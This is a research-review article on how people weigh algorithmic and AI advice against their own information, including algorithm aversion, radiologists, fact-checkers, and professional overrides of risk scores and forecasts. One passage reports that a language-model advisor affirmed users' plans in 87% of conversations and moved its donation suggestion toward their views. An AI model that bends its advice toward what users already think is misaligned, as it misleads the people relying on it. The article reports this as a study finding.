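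The preference also weakened when choosing the algorithm meant giving up one's own judgment. Logg and colleagues told 403 people that they would estimate how a US state ranked for airline passengers, and asked in advance whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's. A smaller majority, 66%, chose it over their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people had more confidence in their own estimate than in a stranger's. The 66% figure is more relevant to overrides, because anyone considering one is also choosing between an algorithm's judgment and their own.

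Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security. One question used the photograph, and the others asked about Tesla's sales, sanctions over a cyberattack and the start of Britain's exit from the EU. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, whereas the public gave advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than from other forecasters. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice was attributed to other forecasters, but the public did better when it was attributed to an algorithm, because the professionals discounted advice that was generally good. However, the accuracy comparison rests on only three events and a modest number of professionals.

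### After people have seen an algorithm err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people avoid algorithms, which seems to contradict Logg and colleagues' findings. Most of the difference comes from what the participants had seen beforehand.

In the first of the five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They predicted how well each applicant would do compared with classmates, using eight facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Before the paid round, one group watched the model make 15 forecasts, a second made 15 forecasts of their own, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The first three groups learned the true results after the forecasts. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for the next ten applicants.

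The model was the better choice for every group. In the paid round its forecasts missed by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27. Dietvorst and colleagues also ran an online version in which 1,036 people ranked US states by airline passengers, and there the participants' errors were nearly twice the model's. Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, give the number of people who chose the model, from which these percentages follow:

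| Forecasts seen before choosing | Chose the model: applicants | Chose the model: airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 54% |
| Only their own | 63% | 60% |
| Only the model's | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

People were less likely to choose the model after seeing it make errors, even though most of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw it do better. Seeing their own errors made no significant difference to their choice. In another study, participants showed the same pattern when choosing between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in their own judgment cannot be the whole explanation. People who had seen neither set of forecasts mostly chose the model, which is consistent with the findings of Logg and colleagues, whose participants also had no record of the algorithm's errors.

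Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because people's initial expectations were far too high. In the airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and those who had watched it forecast expected 15. It actually got 6. But people lowered their expectations of themselves just as sharply, from 17 states before making any forecasts to 8 afterward, and remained as willing as before to bet on themselves. They actually got about 2. The aversion to the model therefore seems to involve more than a lower estimate of its accuracy.

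The kind of error an advisor makes matters as much as the number of errors when someone is deciding when to override it. A driver whose planner once chose a flooded road can check for floods after heavy rain and keep using the planner on dry days. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could not be selective in this way, because they had to accept or reject the model for all ten applicants at once.

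### Why people want a human to see their case

Prior experience of errors does not explain every conflicting result. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants and proposed a "capability-personalization framework". The framework predicts that people prefer AI only if they consider it more capable than a human at the task and think the task does not require attention to the individual.

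The data fit this on average. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50. But individual studies varied a good deal. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation*, which repeats the analysis without eight outliers, a new study that met both conditions could plausibly find anything from a slight preference for humans (−0.14) to a clear preference for AI (0.67).

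The framework accounts for much of the difference between the two famous papers. Guessing a weight from a photograph seems suited to a machine and requires no personal treatment, so people favor the algorithm. Watching a model err makes it seem less capable, so people turn away from it. Personalization may also help explain why seeing the model's errors reduced support for it by about 40 percentage points among the admissions officers but only 14 in the airline study. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought humans were better than the model at treating each student individually and at detecting exceptions, but they did not think this about states. The two studies also differed in other ways, including the size of the model's advantage, so this explanation is tentative. The attraction experiment fits the framework less well, since people preferred the algorithm's advice on what seems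 a very personal question. Perhaps it mattered that they were predicting a stranger's tastes rather than asking for advice about their own lives.

People's wish for personal treatment partly reflects a belief that AI lacks local information about them. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Jackson Lu, one of the researchers behind the framework, explains that people feel AI "can't grasp their personal situations" and want a doctor or recruiter who sees them as distinct from others. Sometimes they are right, as with a pianist for whom swollen fingers would be a disaster, a fact the AI advisor may well not have. Often, though, people have only a general feeling of being different, which doesn't help them decide which recommendation to reject or what to do instead. Someone who avoids AI for every medical question because medicine is personal will miss good advice whenever their circumstances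 are ordinary.

The pianist can tell the AI advisor about the piano. A patient who cannot name any fact the AI is missing has no local information to weigh, but may still want a human doctor for other reasons, such as sympathy.

### Language models as advisors

The capability-personalization meta-analysis covers articles from 2000 to 2022, before most people had used a chatbot for advice. Newer experiments suggest that people now rate AI advice highly, but the advice does not always change their decisions.

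In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared advice from language models with the most popular Reddit replies to questions about everyday well-being. Across two studies with 210 participants, they ranked the models' advice higher overall and on warmth and effectiveness, but they were judging advice given to someone else. A meta-analysis summarized in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people who only evaluated advice showed no clear preference between AI and humans, while people who had to decide whether to follow it generally preferred human advice.

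In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. Participants rated the AI advisor as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human one, by about 0.9 standard deviations. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The evidence against any effect of the AI was weak, so a small effect remains possible.

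This does not mean that the participants wrongly ignored good advice, because how much of a prize someone wants to give away depends on their own values and finances, which they know better than any advisor. The AI also usually agreed with them, affirming the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisors. The weight of advice is hard to use for an advisor that moves toward the user's view, because the formula assumes that the advice stays fixed while the judge's estimate changes.

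People gave AI advice considerable weight in one forecasting experiment. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* describes the experiment, in which 69 people made forecasts in the role of a city manager. After seeing two recommendations, one labeled as coming from their organization's AI and the other from a personal AI assistant, they kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast. That would be the right share if all three forecasts were equally good and their errors were independent. Because the researchers set the numbers, the experiment measures how people respond to an AI label more than to a real assistant.

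### What an average weight leaves out

Suppose four shop managers each make a first estimate of 100 sales every week and receive an AI forecast of 160. In eight weeks out of ten the forecast is exactly right. In the other two, the street is closed and the manager's 100 is exactly right. The managers use the forecast differently:

| Manager | Weight in ordinary weeks | Weight when the street is closed | Average weight | Average error |
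|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 33.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 24.0 |
| C | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 | 48.0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 26.4 |

Managers A, B and C all give the forecast an average weight of 0.4, close to the 0.39 in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, but C's average error is twice B's. Manager D gives the forecast more weight than B does and still does slightly worse, because D gives it the same weight every week, which is called naive advice weighting. The best manager would give the forecast a weight of 1 in ordinary weeks and 0 when the street is closed.

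Efforts to reduce algorithm aversion mostly aim to turn people like A into people like D. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments on such efforts and found a modest overall effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. One promising approach was to tell people how many others had found the algorithm useful. That may help someone who ignores good forecasts, but it won't help a manager notice that the street is closed. If it works too well, it could also encourage automation bias, the habit of following a machine despite evidence that it is wrong.

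Averages make it hard to judge whether people rely on advice appropriately, as the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' study show. They gave little weight to advice that put the chance at 12% that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of 2016. A government did so on December 29. The professionals might conceivably have known something that justified a higher figure, in which case ignoring the advice would have been sensible. But they also discounted advice about how much a stranger in a photograph weighed, where they had no such knowledge. Logg and colleagues did not record what each person knew, so their experiment cannot separate a justified departure from a general reluctance to take advice. To do that, researchers have to vary whether a person has a useful fact that the advisor lacks, and compare how much weight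 the person gives the advice with and without it.

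## Why people misjudge when their own information matters

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong ran experiments of this kind for *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. Participants predicted demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm that lacked one fact about each product. The researchers had invented the products, so they knew exactly how much that fact was worth. They set demand by a formula:

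$$\text{demand}=131+1.6\times\text{shared feature}+0.75\times\text{local feature}+\text{noise}$$

The algorithm used only the shared feature, while the participants saw both. The noise is random variation that neither could predict.

### One average for two different cases

Suppose a product has a shared feature of 50, so the algorithm forecasts $131+1.6\times 50=211$. A participant first guesses 240 and then gives the algorithm a weight of 0.3, which brings the final answer to $0.7\times 240+0.3\times 211=231.3$. How good that answer is depends on the local feature:

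| | Local feature of 100 | Local feature of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected demand | 286 | 214 |
| Algorithm's forecast | 211 | 211 |
| Participant's first guess | 240 | 240 |
| Final answer with a weight of 0.3 | 231.3 | 231.3 |
| Error of the final answer | 54.7 too low | 17.3 too high |
| Weight that would have been right | −1.59 | 0.90 |

When the local feature is 100, it adds 75 to expected demand. The right answer, 286, lies outside the range between the participant's guess and the algorithm's forecast, so no average of the two can equal it. The guess was already too close to the forecast, and averaging moved it closer. When the local feature is 4, it adds only 3, so the participant knows almost nothing useful that the algorithm doesn't and should move about 90% of the way to the forecast.

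Naive advice weighting gives a wrong estimate in at least one of these cases, whatever constant weight the participant uses. With a weight of 0.9, the participant's final estimate is 213.9 for both products, which is almost exactly right for the second and 72 too low for the first.

The usual way of scoring advice-taking would give a weight of 0 both to the perfect answer of 286 and to the answer of a participant who ignored the algorithm and stayed at 240.

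In the first experiment, the 359 participants did lean toward a constant weight. When the products mixed useful and useless local information, this habit raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. A constant weight does less damage when local information is equally useful every time, because a person can settle on one weight that suits it. A shop manager whose street closes only in some weeks would need to change the weight from week to week.

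### Why averaging loses the local fact

A first guess is a single number, and it combines what the person knows with what the person gets wrong. Let $a$ be the advice, $u$ the true effect of the local fact and $e$ the person's mistake. The right answer is $a+u$, and the first guess is $a+u+e$. If the person gives the advice a weight of $w$, the error that remains is

$$(1-w)e-wu$$

A higher weight removes more of the mistake but also more of the local effect. For the product with a local feature of 100, the local effect $u$ is 75 and the mistake $e$ is −46. A weight of 0.3 leaves 32.2 of the mistake and removes 22.5 of the local effect. Both lower the answer, which gives the error of 54.7.

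*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) describes a similar trade-off in averaging several people's forecasts. If two forecasters share one fact and each also has a private fact, the average gives the shared fact its full weight and each private fact only half. Scaling the average up can restore the private facts to full weight, but it then gives the shared fact too much. The paper shows that scaling up can still be worth doing, because there is no way to separate the shared information from the private using the forecasts alone.

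A person with a local fact is better placed because they know which part of their view comes from it. They can start from the advice and add only the effect of that fact. For the two products, this gives $211+75=286$ and $211+3=214$, both exactly right. The person's own reading of the shared feature isn't used, so mistakes in it don't affect the result.

They still have to estimate what the local fact is worth, but even a poor estimate can beat averaging. Someone who thinks that a local feature of 100 adds only 50 ends at 261, which is 25 too low, while averaging gives an answer 54.7 too low. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* had earlier proposed asking people for this adjustment instead of a full forecast, and proved in a simplified model that random human error makes asking for the adjustment better. For yes-or-no choices, the equivalent adjustment is to multiply the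 advisor's odds by the likelihood ratio of the local fact.

The correction is this simple only because the algorithm's 211 leaves out the local feature. A formula fitted to past sales would normally include the feature's average effect. If the local feature averages 40 and is unrelated to the shared one, the formula would forecast 241 for this product. When the local feature is 4, the person should then subtract 27, even though the feature raises demand. The person has to add the difference between the feature's effect in this case and its average effect. A manager in a rainy town shouldn't lower every forecast because of the rain, which past sales already reflect, but might lower one because of a storm.

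### Telling people what the algorithm uses

People can only make this correction if they know which facts the advice already includes. The second experiment, with 521 people, tested *feature transparency*, which means telling users which facts the algorithm considers. Feature transparency cut prediction error by 25%, although participants did not learn how the algorithm combined those facts. Telling people how much data the algorithm had learned from did not help significantly.

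The difference makes sense because the amount of training data is a reason to trust the algorithm more or less in general, so it might change the constant weight a person gives it from 0.3 to 0.5. From a list of inputs, the person can work out which of their own reasons to set aside and which to keep.

In the third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to get people to stop averaging. They asked participants to use only their local information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm, and this cut error by 34%. The 25% and 34% figures come from different experiments, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of which method works better. But both results suggest that much of the original error came from not knowing how to use the advice, which is easier to fix than a dislike of algorithms.

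It is less certain how far this applies to real decisions. In the experiment, the local fact was a true and relevant number on the screen, and each unit of it always added the same amount to demand. The driver in the flooded valley has to notice that the neighbor's remark matters, decide whether to believe it, and work out what it implies before weighing it against the planner's route. The experiments test only that last step, so they may understate how often people go wrong.

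Adding a fixed amount may also be the wrong correction. If a street closure reduces a shop's customers by 40%, the manager should subtract more from the AI's forecast in a busy week than in a quiet one, so the correction depends on the shared information as well as the local fact. With several local facts, the person also has to consider whether they overlap, since a car park may be empty because the street is closed.

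Some real cases are easier because the choice is all or nothing. A driver either takes the valley road or doesn't, and hardly anyone who can see water across it would try to average what they see with the AI's advice. Naive advice weighting is more of a danger with quantities and probabilities, where a compromise is always available and usually looks reasonable.

The demand task is also unusual because the algorithm handled the shared feature perfectly, so participants lost nothing by discarding their own view of it. If an advisor makes mistakes with the shared information, the person's own view of it has some value, and the additive correction ignores that view.

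### Radiologists who knew what the AI lacked

Radiologists face a more complicated version of the problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients and estimate the probability of various conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray and, depending on the round, also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's history, both or neither.

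The history was local information because the AI received only the image. It contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can change how a radiologist reads the image. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung is likely to be pus from pneumonia, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists, who had seen both the X-ray and the history. By that standard, the AI, a 2019 image classifier, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

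The history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the specialists' verdicts by 4.0%. The AI's predictions did not reduce it significantly, even though they moved the radiologists' probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's. There was no sign that seeing the AI's predictions made the history less useful. The history may look more helpful than it was, because the researchers measured accuracy against the verdicts of specialists who had read the same notes. Still, the radiologists seem to have used their local information reasonably well and the AI badly.

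The radiologists also knew what the AI was missing. The researchers had told them that it used only the X-ray, shown them its output for 50 example patients and made them pass a comprehension test. So they had feature transparency from the start, and on average the AI still did not help them. In the demand task, the local fact was a separate number that participants could add to the forecast, but a radiologist forms one impression from the image and the notes together and may find it hard to say afterward how much of it came from the notes. Misuse of local information cannot explain why the AI also failed to help in the rounds without any history, when the radiologist and the AI saw only the same X-ray.

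### Treating the AI as an independent witness

On average, the AI did not change the radiologists' accuracy, because gains in some cases canceled out losses in others. It made them more accurate when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who would have been uncertain without it, but reduced the accuracy of those who would have been confident, and usually right, that nothing was wrong.

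To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds. In simplified form it is

$$\log(\text{final odds})=b\,\log(\text{likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction})+d\,\log(\text{own odds})$$

Someone who combines the evidence perfectly gives full weight to both the AI's prediction and their own judgment ($b=d=1$), and uses a likelihood ratio that allows for what they have already seen in the X-ray. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own judgment, so they gave the AI far too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, as if it came from a different scan.

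The second error can move a person in the wrong direction. For example, a radiologist checking an X-ray for a condition that affects 10% of patients might put the probability at 60%, then learn that the AI puts it at 30%. By itself, the AI's prediction is evidence for the condition, because 30% is three times the usual rate. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's probability rises from 60% to 67%.

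The AI has seen the same cloudy patch, so raising the probability would count that patch twice, the same mistake as with the driver who hears a flood warning on a wet morning. Raising it would be right if the AI had examined different evidence. Suppose that when an X-ray looks bad enough for a radiologist to say 60%, the AI usually says about 50%. If the AI says 30%, it has found less cause for concern than it usually does in such X-rays, and the radiologist should become less worried.

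Giving the AI too little weight could not have caused the harm by itself. A radiologist who made only that error would adjust their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, so the AI would still help a little. A model in which radiologists also ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own fits the data much better than versions in which they account for it.

The researchers also sorted the cases by whether seeing the AI should help or harm somebody who ignores the overlap. The average gap to the specialists' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.095 where the theory predicted help and rose by 0.042 where it predicted harm. They did not register this analysis in advance, so it is less secure than the average results, but the pattern would be strange if the radiologists were ignoring the AI.

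With the AI, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which radiologists with a better idea of their own accuracy gained more, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit.

### Fact-checkers who were too sure of themselves

People can also underuse good advice because they overrate their own information. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied members of the US public who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, participants saw a probability that it was true from GPT-4o, one of the best language models available in mid-2024. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to be well calibrated. The model had no internet access, but participants could search the web, so they could often find evidence that the model did not have.

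The AI did improve accuracy in the second round of this study, where people classified 72.3% of statements correctly with it and 68.9% without it. People's own judgment also helped. In the first round, when the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, which is no more useful than a coin toss, participants were right 62% of the time. But when the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

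Participants were often wrong when they felt certain. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. Overconfidence was worst among people who had not looked anything up, who were also the least likely to know something the AI didn't. Feeling sure is therefore a poor sign of having useful local information. A participant who can point to a web page contradicting the AI has a much better reason to disagree.

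The researchers then calculated how accurate people would have been without each bias. Correcting the weight people gave their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Correcting the weight they gave the AI would have raised it by only 0.1 points, and combining everything perfectly would have raised it by 2.2. This analysis was also not part of the original plan, and it assumes that everyone combines information by the same rule.

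The fact-checkers and the radiologists both gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment, but for different reasons. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky fitted a model like the one used for the radiologists to their own data and found a weight of 0.8 on the AI and 1.6 on the person's own information. The table applies both sets of weights to a person who is 70% sure of something. It assumes that the chance started at 50% and that the person and the AI have independent evidence.

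| | Ideal | Radiologists | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the AI | 1 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Weight on own information | 1 | 0.88 | 1.6 |
| Final probability if the AI says 30% | 50% | 63% | 66% |
| Final probability if the AI says 70% | 84% | 72% | 88% |

When the AI disagrees, both the radiologists and the fact-checkers favor their own judgment, so their decisions alone would not distinguish the two groups. When the AI agrees, the radiologists barely become more confident, while the fact-checkers become too confident. Persuading people that the AI is accurate might therefore help the radiologists but do little for the fact-checkers, who need a more realistic view of their own answers. That may be hard to achieve, because they were still overconfident even though they saw the correct answer after every statement.

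Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. The national security professionals who discounted every kind of advice fit this idea. However, only 16% of the radiologists said they thought the AI was inaccurate, so if most of them distrusted it, they did not say so. The two experiments also differed in the task, the AI and the feedback participants received, any of which could explain the contrast.

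The two groups also differed in how much information they shared with the AI. The radiologists and their AI had looked at the same image. Among the fact-checkers, after controlling for whether a statement was true, people's own assessments correlated with the AI's at only 0.13 to 0.20. Treating the AI as an independent source was therefore close to correct for them, which may partly explain why they benefited from it on average and the radiologists did not.

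### When people stop looking

Advice can also affect whether a person acquires local information. The fact-checkers consulted an outside source for 69% of statements without AI and for 63% when they saw the AI's assessment. They spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true.

That is mostly a sensible way to save effort, and the overall loss was small. The loss was clearest for statements that the AI rated as less than 25% likely to be true, where the chance that a participant's own information pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points. The radiologists did not save effort this way, and took about 4% longer with the AI. But they already had the history on their screens, whereas the fact-checkers had to find their evidence.

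The fact-checkers' habits do more harm when the AI is better. In August 2026, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky updated their study with GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web and so find much of the evidence that only the participants could look up before. On its own, it correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. Its true accuracy is probably higher, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked by hand came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

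They estimate that people who saw this model's assessments and made the final decision would get 83.0% right, 3.4 points fewer than the AI alone. With GPT-4o and the same statements, people who saw the AI's assessment did slightly better than the AI alone, getting 74.1% right compared with 73.3%. For this estimate, they assume that people would respond to a stated 95% from the new model as they did to a stated 95% from the old one. If people trusted the newer model more, the loss would be smaller.

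## What happened when professionals overrode algorithms

In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) examined studies in which clinicians had all the information a formula used, plus some it lacked, such as an interview. The clinicians still did not outperform the formula, and the extra information often failed even to narrow the gap. When clinicians could freely change a formula's conclusions, they made too many exceptions and so overturned more correct conclusions than wrong ones.

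This weakens the argument that an override is justified because the professional knows things the computer doesn't. The clinicians in these studies all had such knowledge, and it did not help them. An interview impression may partly repeat what the test scores show, and it can seem more informative than it is. But like the college counselors, few of these clinicians are likely to have had a fact as decisive as a broken leg. Records of real overrides better show what happens when professionals think they have a specific reason to depart from a formula.

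### Risk scores for offenders

Probation services use scoring tools to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, and most of the tools let the assessor change the result. Researchers judge such tools by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

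*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covered 21 studies of eight tools. Among people whose risk level an assessor had overridden, the tools' original levels predicted reoffending with an AUC of 0.674, compared with 0.593 for the levels assessors chose instead. The assessors' changes lost nearly half of the tools' advantage over chance. In Ontario, assessors overrode the level in 15.4% of 40,539 cases, and 94.1% of those changes raised it. The adjusted levels there also generally predicted reoffending less well than the originals.

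*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) studied 259,571 people under federal supervision in the US after a conviction. A probation officer scores each person on 15 factors, and the total puts the person in one of four risk levels. Officers overrode the level for 10.6% of people, and about 99% of those changes raised it. The table shows how many of the people whose level was overridden reoffended, meaning they were arrested again within two years.

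| Risk level | People at this level before the overrides | People at this level after the overrides | Share who reoffended, by level before | Share who reoffended, by level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12,766 | 175 | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 9,452 | 5,503 | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Moderate | 5,229 | 4,801 | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 33 | 17,001 | 18.2% | 16.9% |

Before the overrides, people at the moderate level reoffended four times as often as people at the low level. Afterward, people at the moderate and high levels reoffended at the same rate. The AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

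Much of that fall came from a policy unrelated to local information. Nearly half of the overrides applied this policy, which let officers raise the level of anyone convicted of a sex offense. Officers put 93% of these people at the top level, so the levels hardly distinguished among them, and the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Discretionary overrides are a better test, because the officer had to justify each one with something about the person and get a supervisor's approval. Those overrides also made the predictions worse, but by less, with the AUC falling from 0.67 to 0.63.

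The officers' stated reasons help explain why. The most common was substance abuse, which officers gave for 25.1% of the discretionary overrides. More than half of all the reasons concerned factors that the tool already scored, such as drug problems, criminal history and unemployment. An officer who raises someone's level for a drug problem that has already added to the score is counting it twice. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officers may think the tool gives such problems too little weight, but formulas are usually better than people at weighing information that both have. Some other reasons were unrelated to risk. For example, officers raised the levels of people with electronic monitoring because monitoring meant more work.

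The AUC cannot show whether officers were right to raise these people's levels, because it compares the overridden people only with one another. If officers had moved everyone in the group up one level, their order and the AUC would have stayed the same. A fairer test compares overridden people with those whose levels the officers left alone.

### Why officers mostly raise the level

If a score is right on average, the facts it lacks must raise some people's risk and lower other people's by the same total amount. But correct overrides need not split evenly between upward and downward. Suppose 100 people have a score that corresponds to a 20% chance of reoffending. Ten of them have a true chance of 47% because of a damaging fact that the tool misses, and the other 90 have a true chance of 17%. An officer who raises the risk level of those ten and leaves the rest alone makes only upward overrides,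 all of them correct.

If the officers had useful information that the score missed, the people whose levels they raised would reoffend far more often than others with the same score. But an earlier federal study of 58,524 assessments, which Cohen and colleagues summarize, found that people with an override reoffended at about the same rate as others at the same original level. The officers' reasons apparently carried little information about who would reoffend.

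Closer supervision might have prevented some crimes, making justified overrides look needless. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because 15.0% of the overridden people reoffended whether they are sorted by their old or new levels. But both groupings contain the same 27,480 people, so the overall rate had to be the same. The explanation is therefore still possible, although supervision would have had to cancel out the extra risk almost exactly.

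Caution accounts for some of the upward skew. Many officers believed that people convicted of sex offenses were untreatable and that the system should "err on the side of caution". Another argument for the policy was that a general tool might not work for this group. Later research found that the federal tool predicted general and violent reoffending among people convicted of sex offenses. In the 2020 data, 13.6% of the people with a sex-offense override reoffended, compared with 18.9% of everyone under supervision. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) found in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* that a similar tool predicted sex offenders' new sexual offenses about as well as their new violent ones. Overrides made that tool less accurate, especially for sex offenders.

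A small chance of a grave harm can justify action, as with the feverish children in Burkina Faso. A new sexual offense is much worse than the average new arrest, which is a reason to supervise a person more closely than others at the same risk level. But the officers changed the risk level itself, treating the severity of the harm as if it made the harm more likely.

Fear of blame may also play a part. If someone an officer left at a low level commits a serious crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody finds out when an officer raises a level and subjects someone to needless supervision. This explanation is a plausible guess, since these studies did not measure fear of blame. Caution and fear of blame can't explain all the results, because downward overrides don't reliably help either. Cohen and colleagues describe a Canadian study of 3,646 people in which assessors lowered 144 levels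 and raised only 93, and the AUC still fell.

Despite these results, Cohen and colleagues do not recommend banning overrides. Officers who could not override the tool might instead adjust its input scores until it gave the level they wanted, which would be harder to detect.

### Stocking shelves and forecasting sales

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a US car-parts chain. The chain's algorithm flagged underperforming products for removal from particular stores, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of those recommendations. The chain followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

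The buyers' overrides had the opposite effect on products new to the market, raising profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The algorithm used car registrations, weather and each product's sales history, which new products lack. The buyers may have known which new parts were in demand because they talked regularly to the manufacturers that supply dealerships. Those manufacturers learn this early because owners get replacement parts through the dealership while their cars are under warranty. The paper's explanation comes from interviews, and the experiment did not test it separately. Most of the chain's products were mature or in decline, with long sales histories, and overriding the algorithm on those lost money.

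Sales forecasts are easier to score because a company usually finds out what customers bought, whichever forecast it used. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose planners could adjust computer-generated forecasts. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies.

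The planners' adjustments reduced average error by a modest 3.6 percentage points in those three companies, as Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. The planners made many small ones, and at one of the companies, a food manufacturer, they adjusted 91% of all forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that some planners changed figures slightly to show that they were doing their job. A planner is more likely to have a good reason for a large change, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Planners also tend to make large changes when the computer's figure looks badly wrong, which leaves more room for improvement.

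Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. In more than a third of the upward adjustments, the planner raised a forecast that was already too high. The likely cause is optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the planners had made only their downward adjustments, the gain would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. They calculated this from the same forecasts that revealed the pattern, so a company that adopted the rule might gain less. They consider a complete ban on upward adjustments unrealistic, since sales promotions do increase demand.

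Later evidence supports the pattern but suggests a smaller overall benefit. *Forecast value added in demand planning* combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to reduce accuracy, and large downward ones were especially likely to improve it.

The probation officers and the planners both tended to raise the number, although a higher number meant bad news in the officers' work and good news in the planners'. Both workplaces gave people a reason to prefer a higher number regardless of the facts.

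### Child protection

In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score to help staff decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. Software calculated the score, from 1 to 20, using government records. A fault sometimes gave the software wrong inputs, often a zero where the records held another value. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether staff followed wrong scores as readily as correct ones.

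Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to leave a report uninvestigated. But the wrong scores still influenced them somewhat, and most of the errors were small, so the study cannot show how well staff would handle a score that was badly wrong.

The staff may not have noticed any fault. They had the caller's account and could look up the records the software was supposed to use, so their judgment would tend to agree more with the correct score than with the faulty one. Someone who saw only the score would have had no basis for overriding it.

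*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomized trial in another US county, covering 4,681 reports to child protective services. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score that predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families, although the teams investigated about the same share of both groups.

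The teams investigated more of the children who were actually coming to harm, but they did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before, so the improvement did not come from following the score. Their notes suggest that because the score already summarized the family's history, they could spend more of the discussion on what it left out, such as who lived in the home and what had changed recently. They may also have been considering whether an investigation would help, while the score predicts only how much danger a child is in. For example, a family with a long record may score high although nothing has changed since the last visit, and a dangerous new adult may have moved in with a family that scores low.

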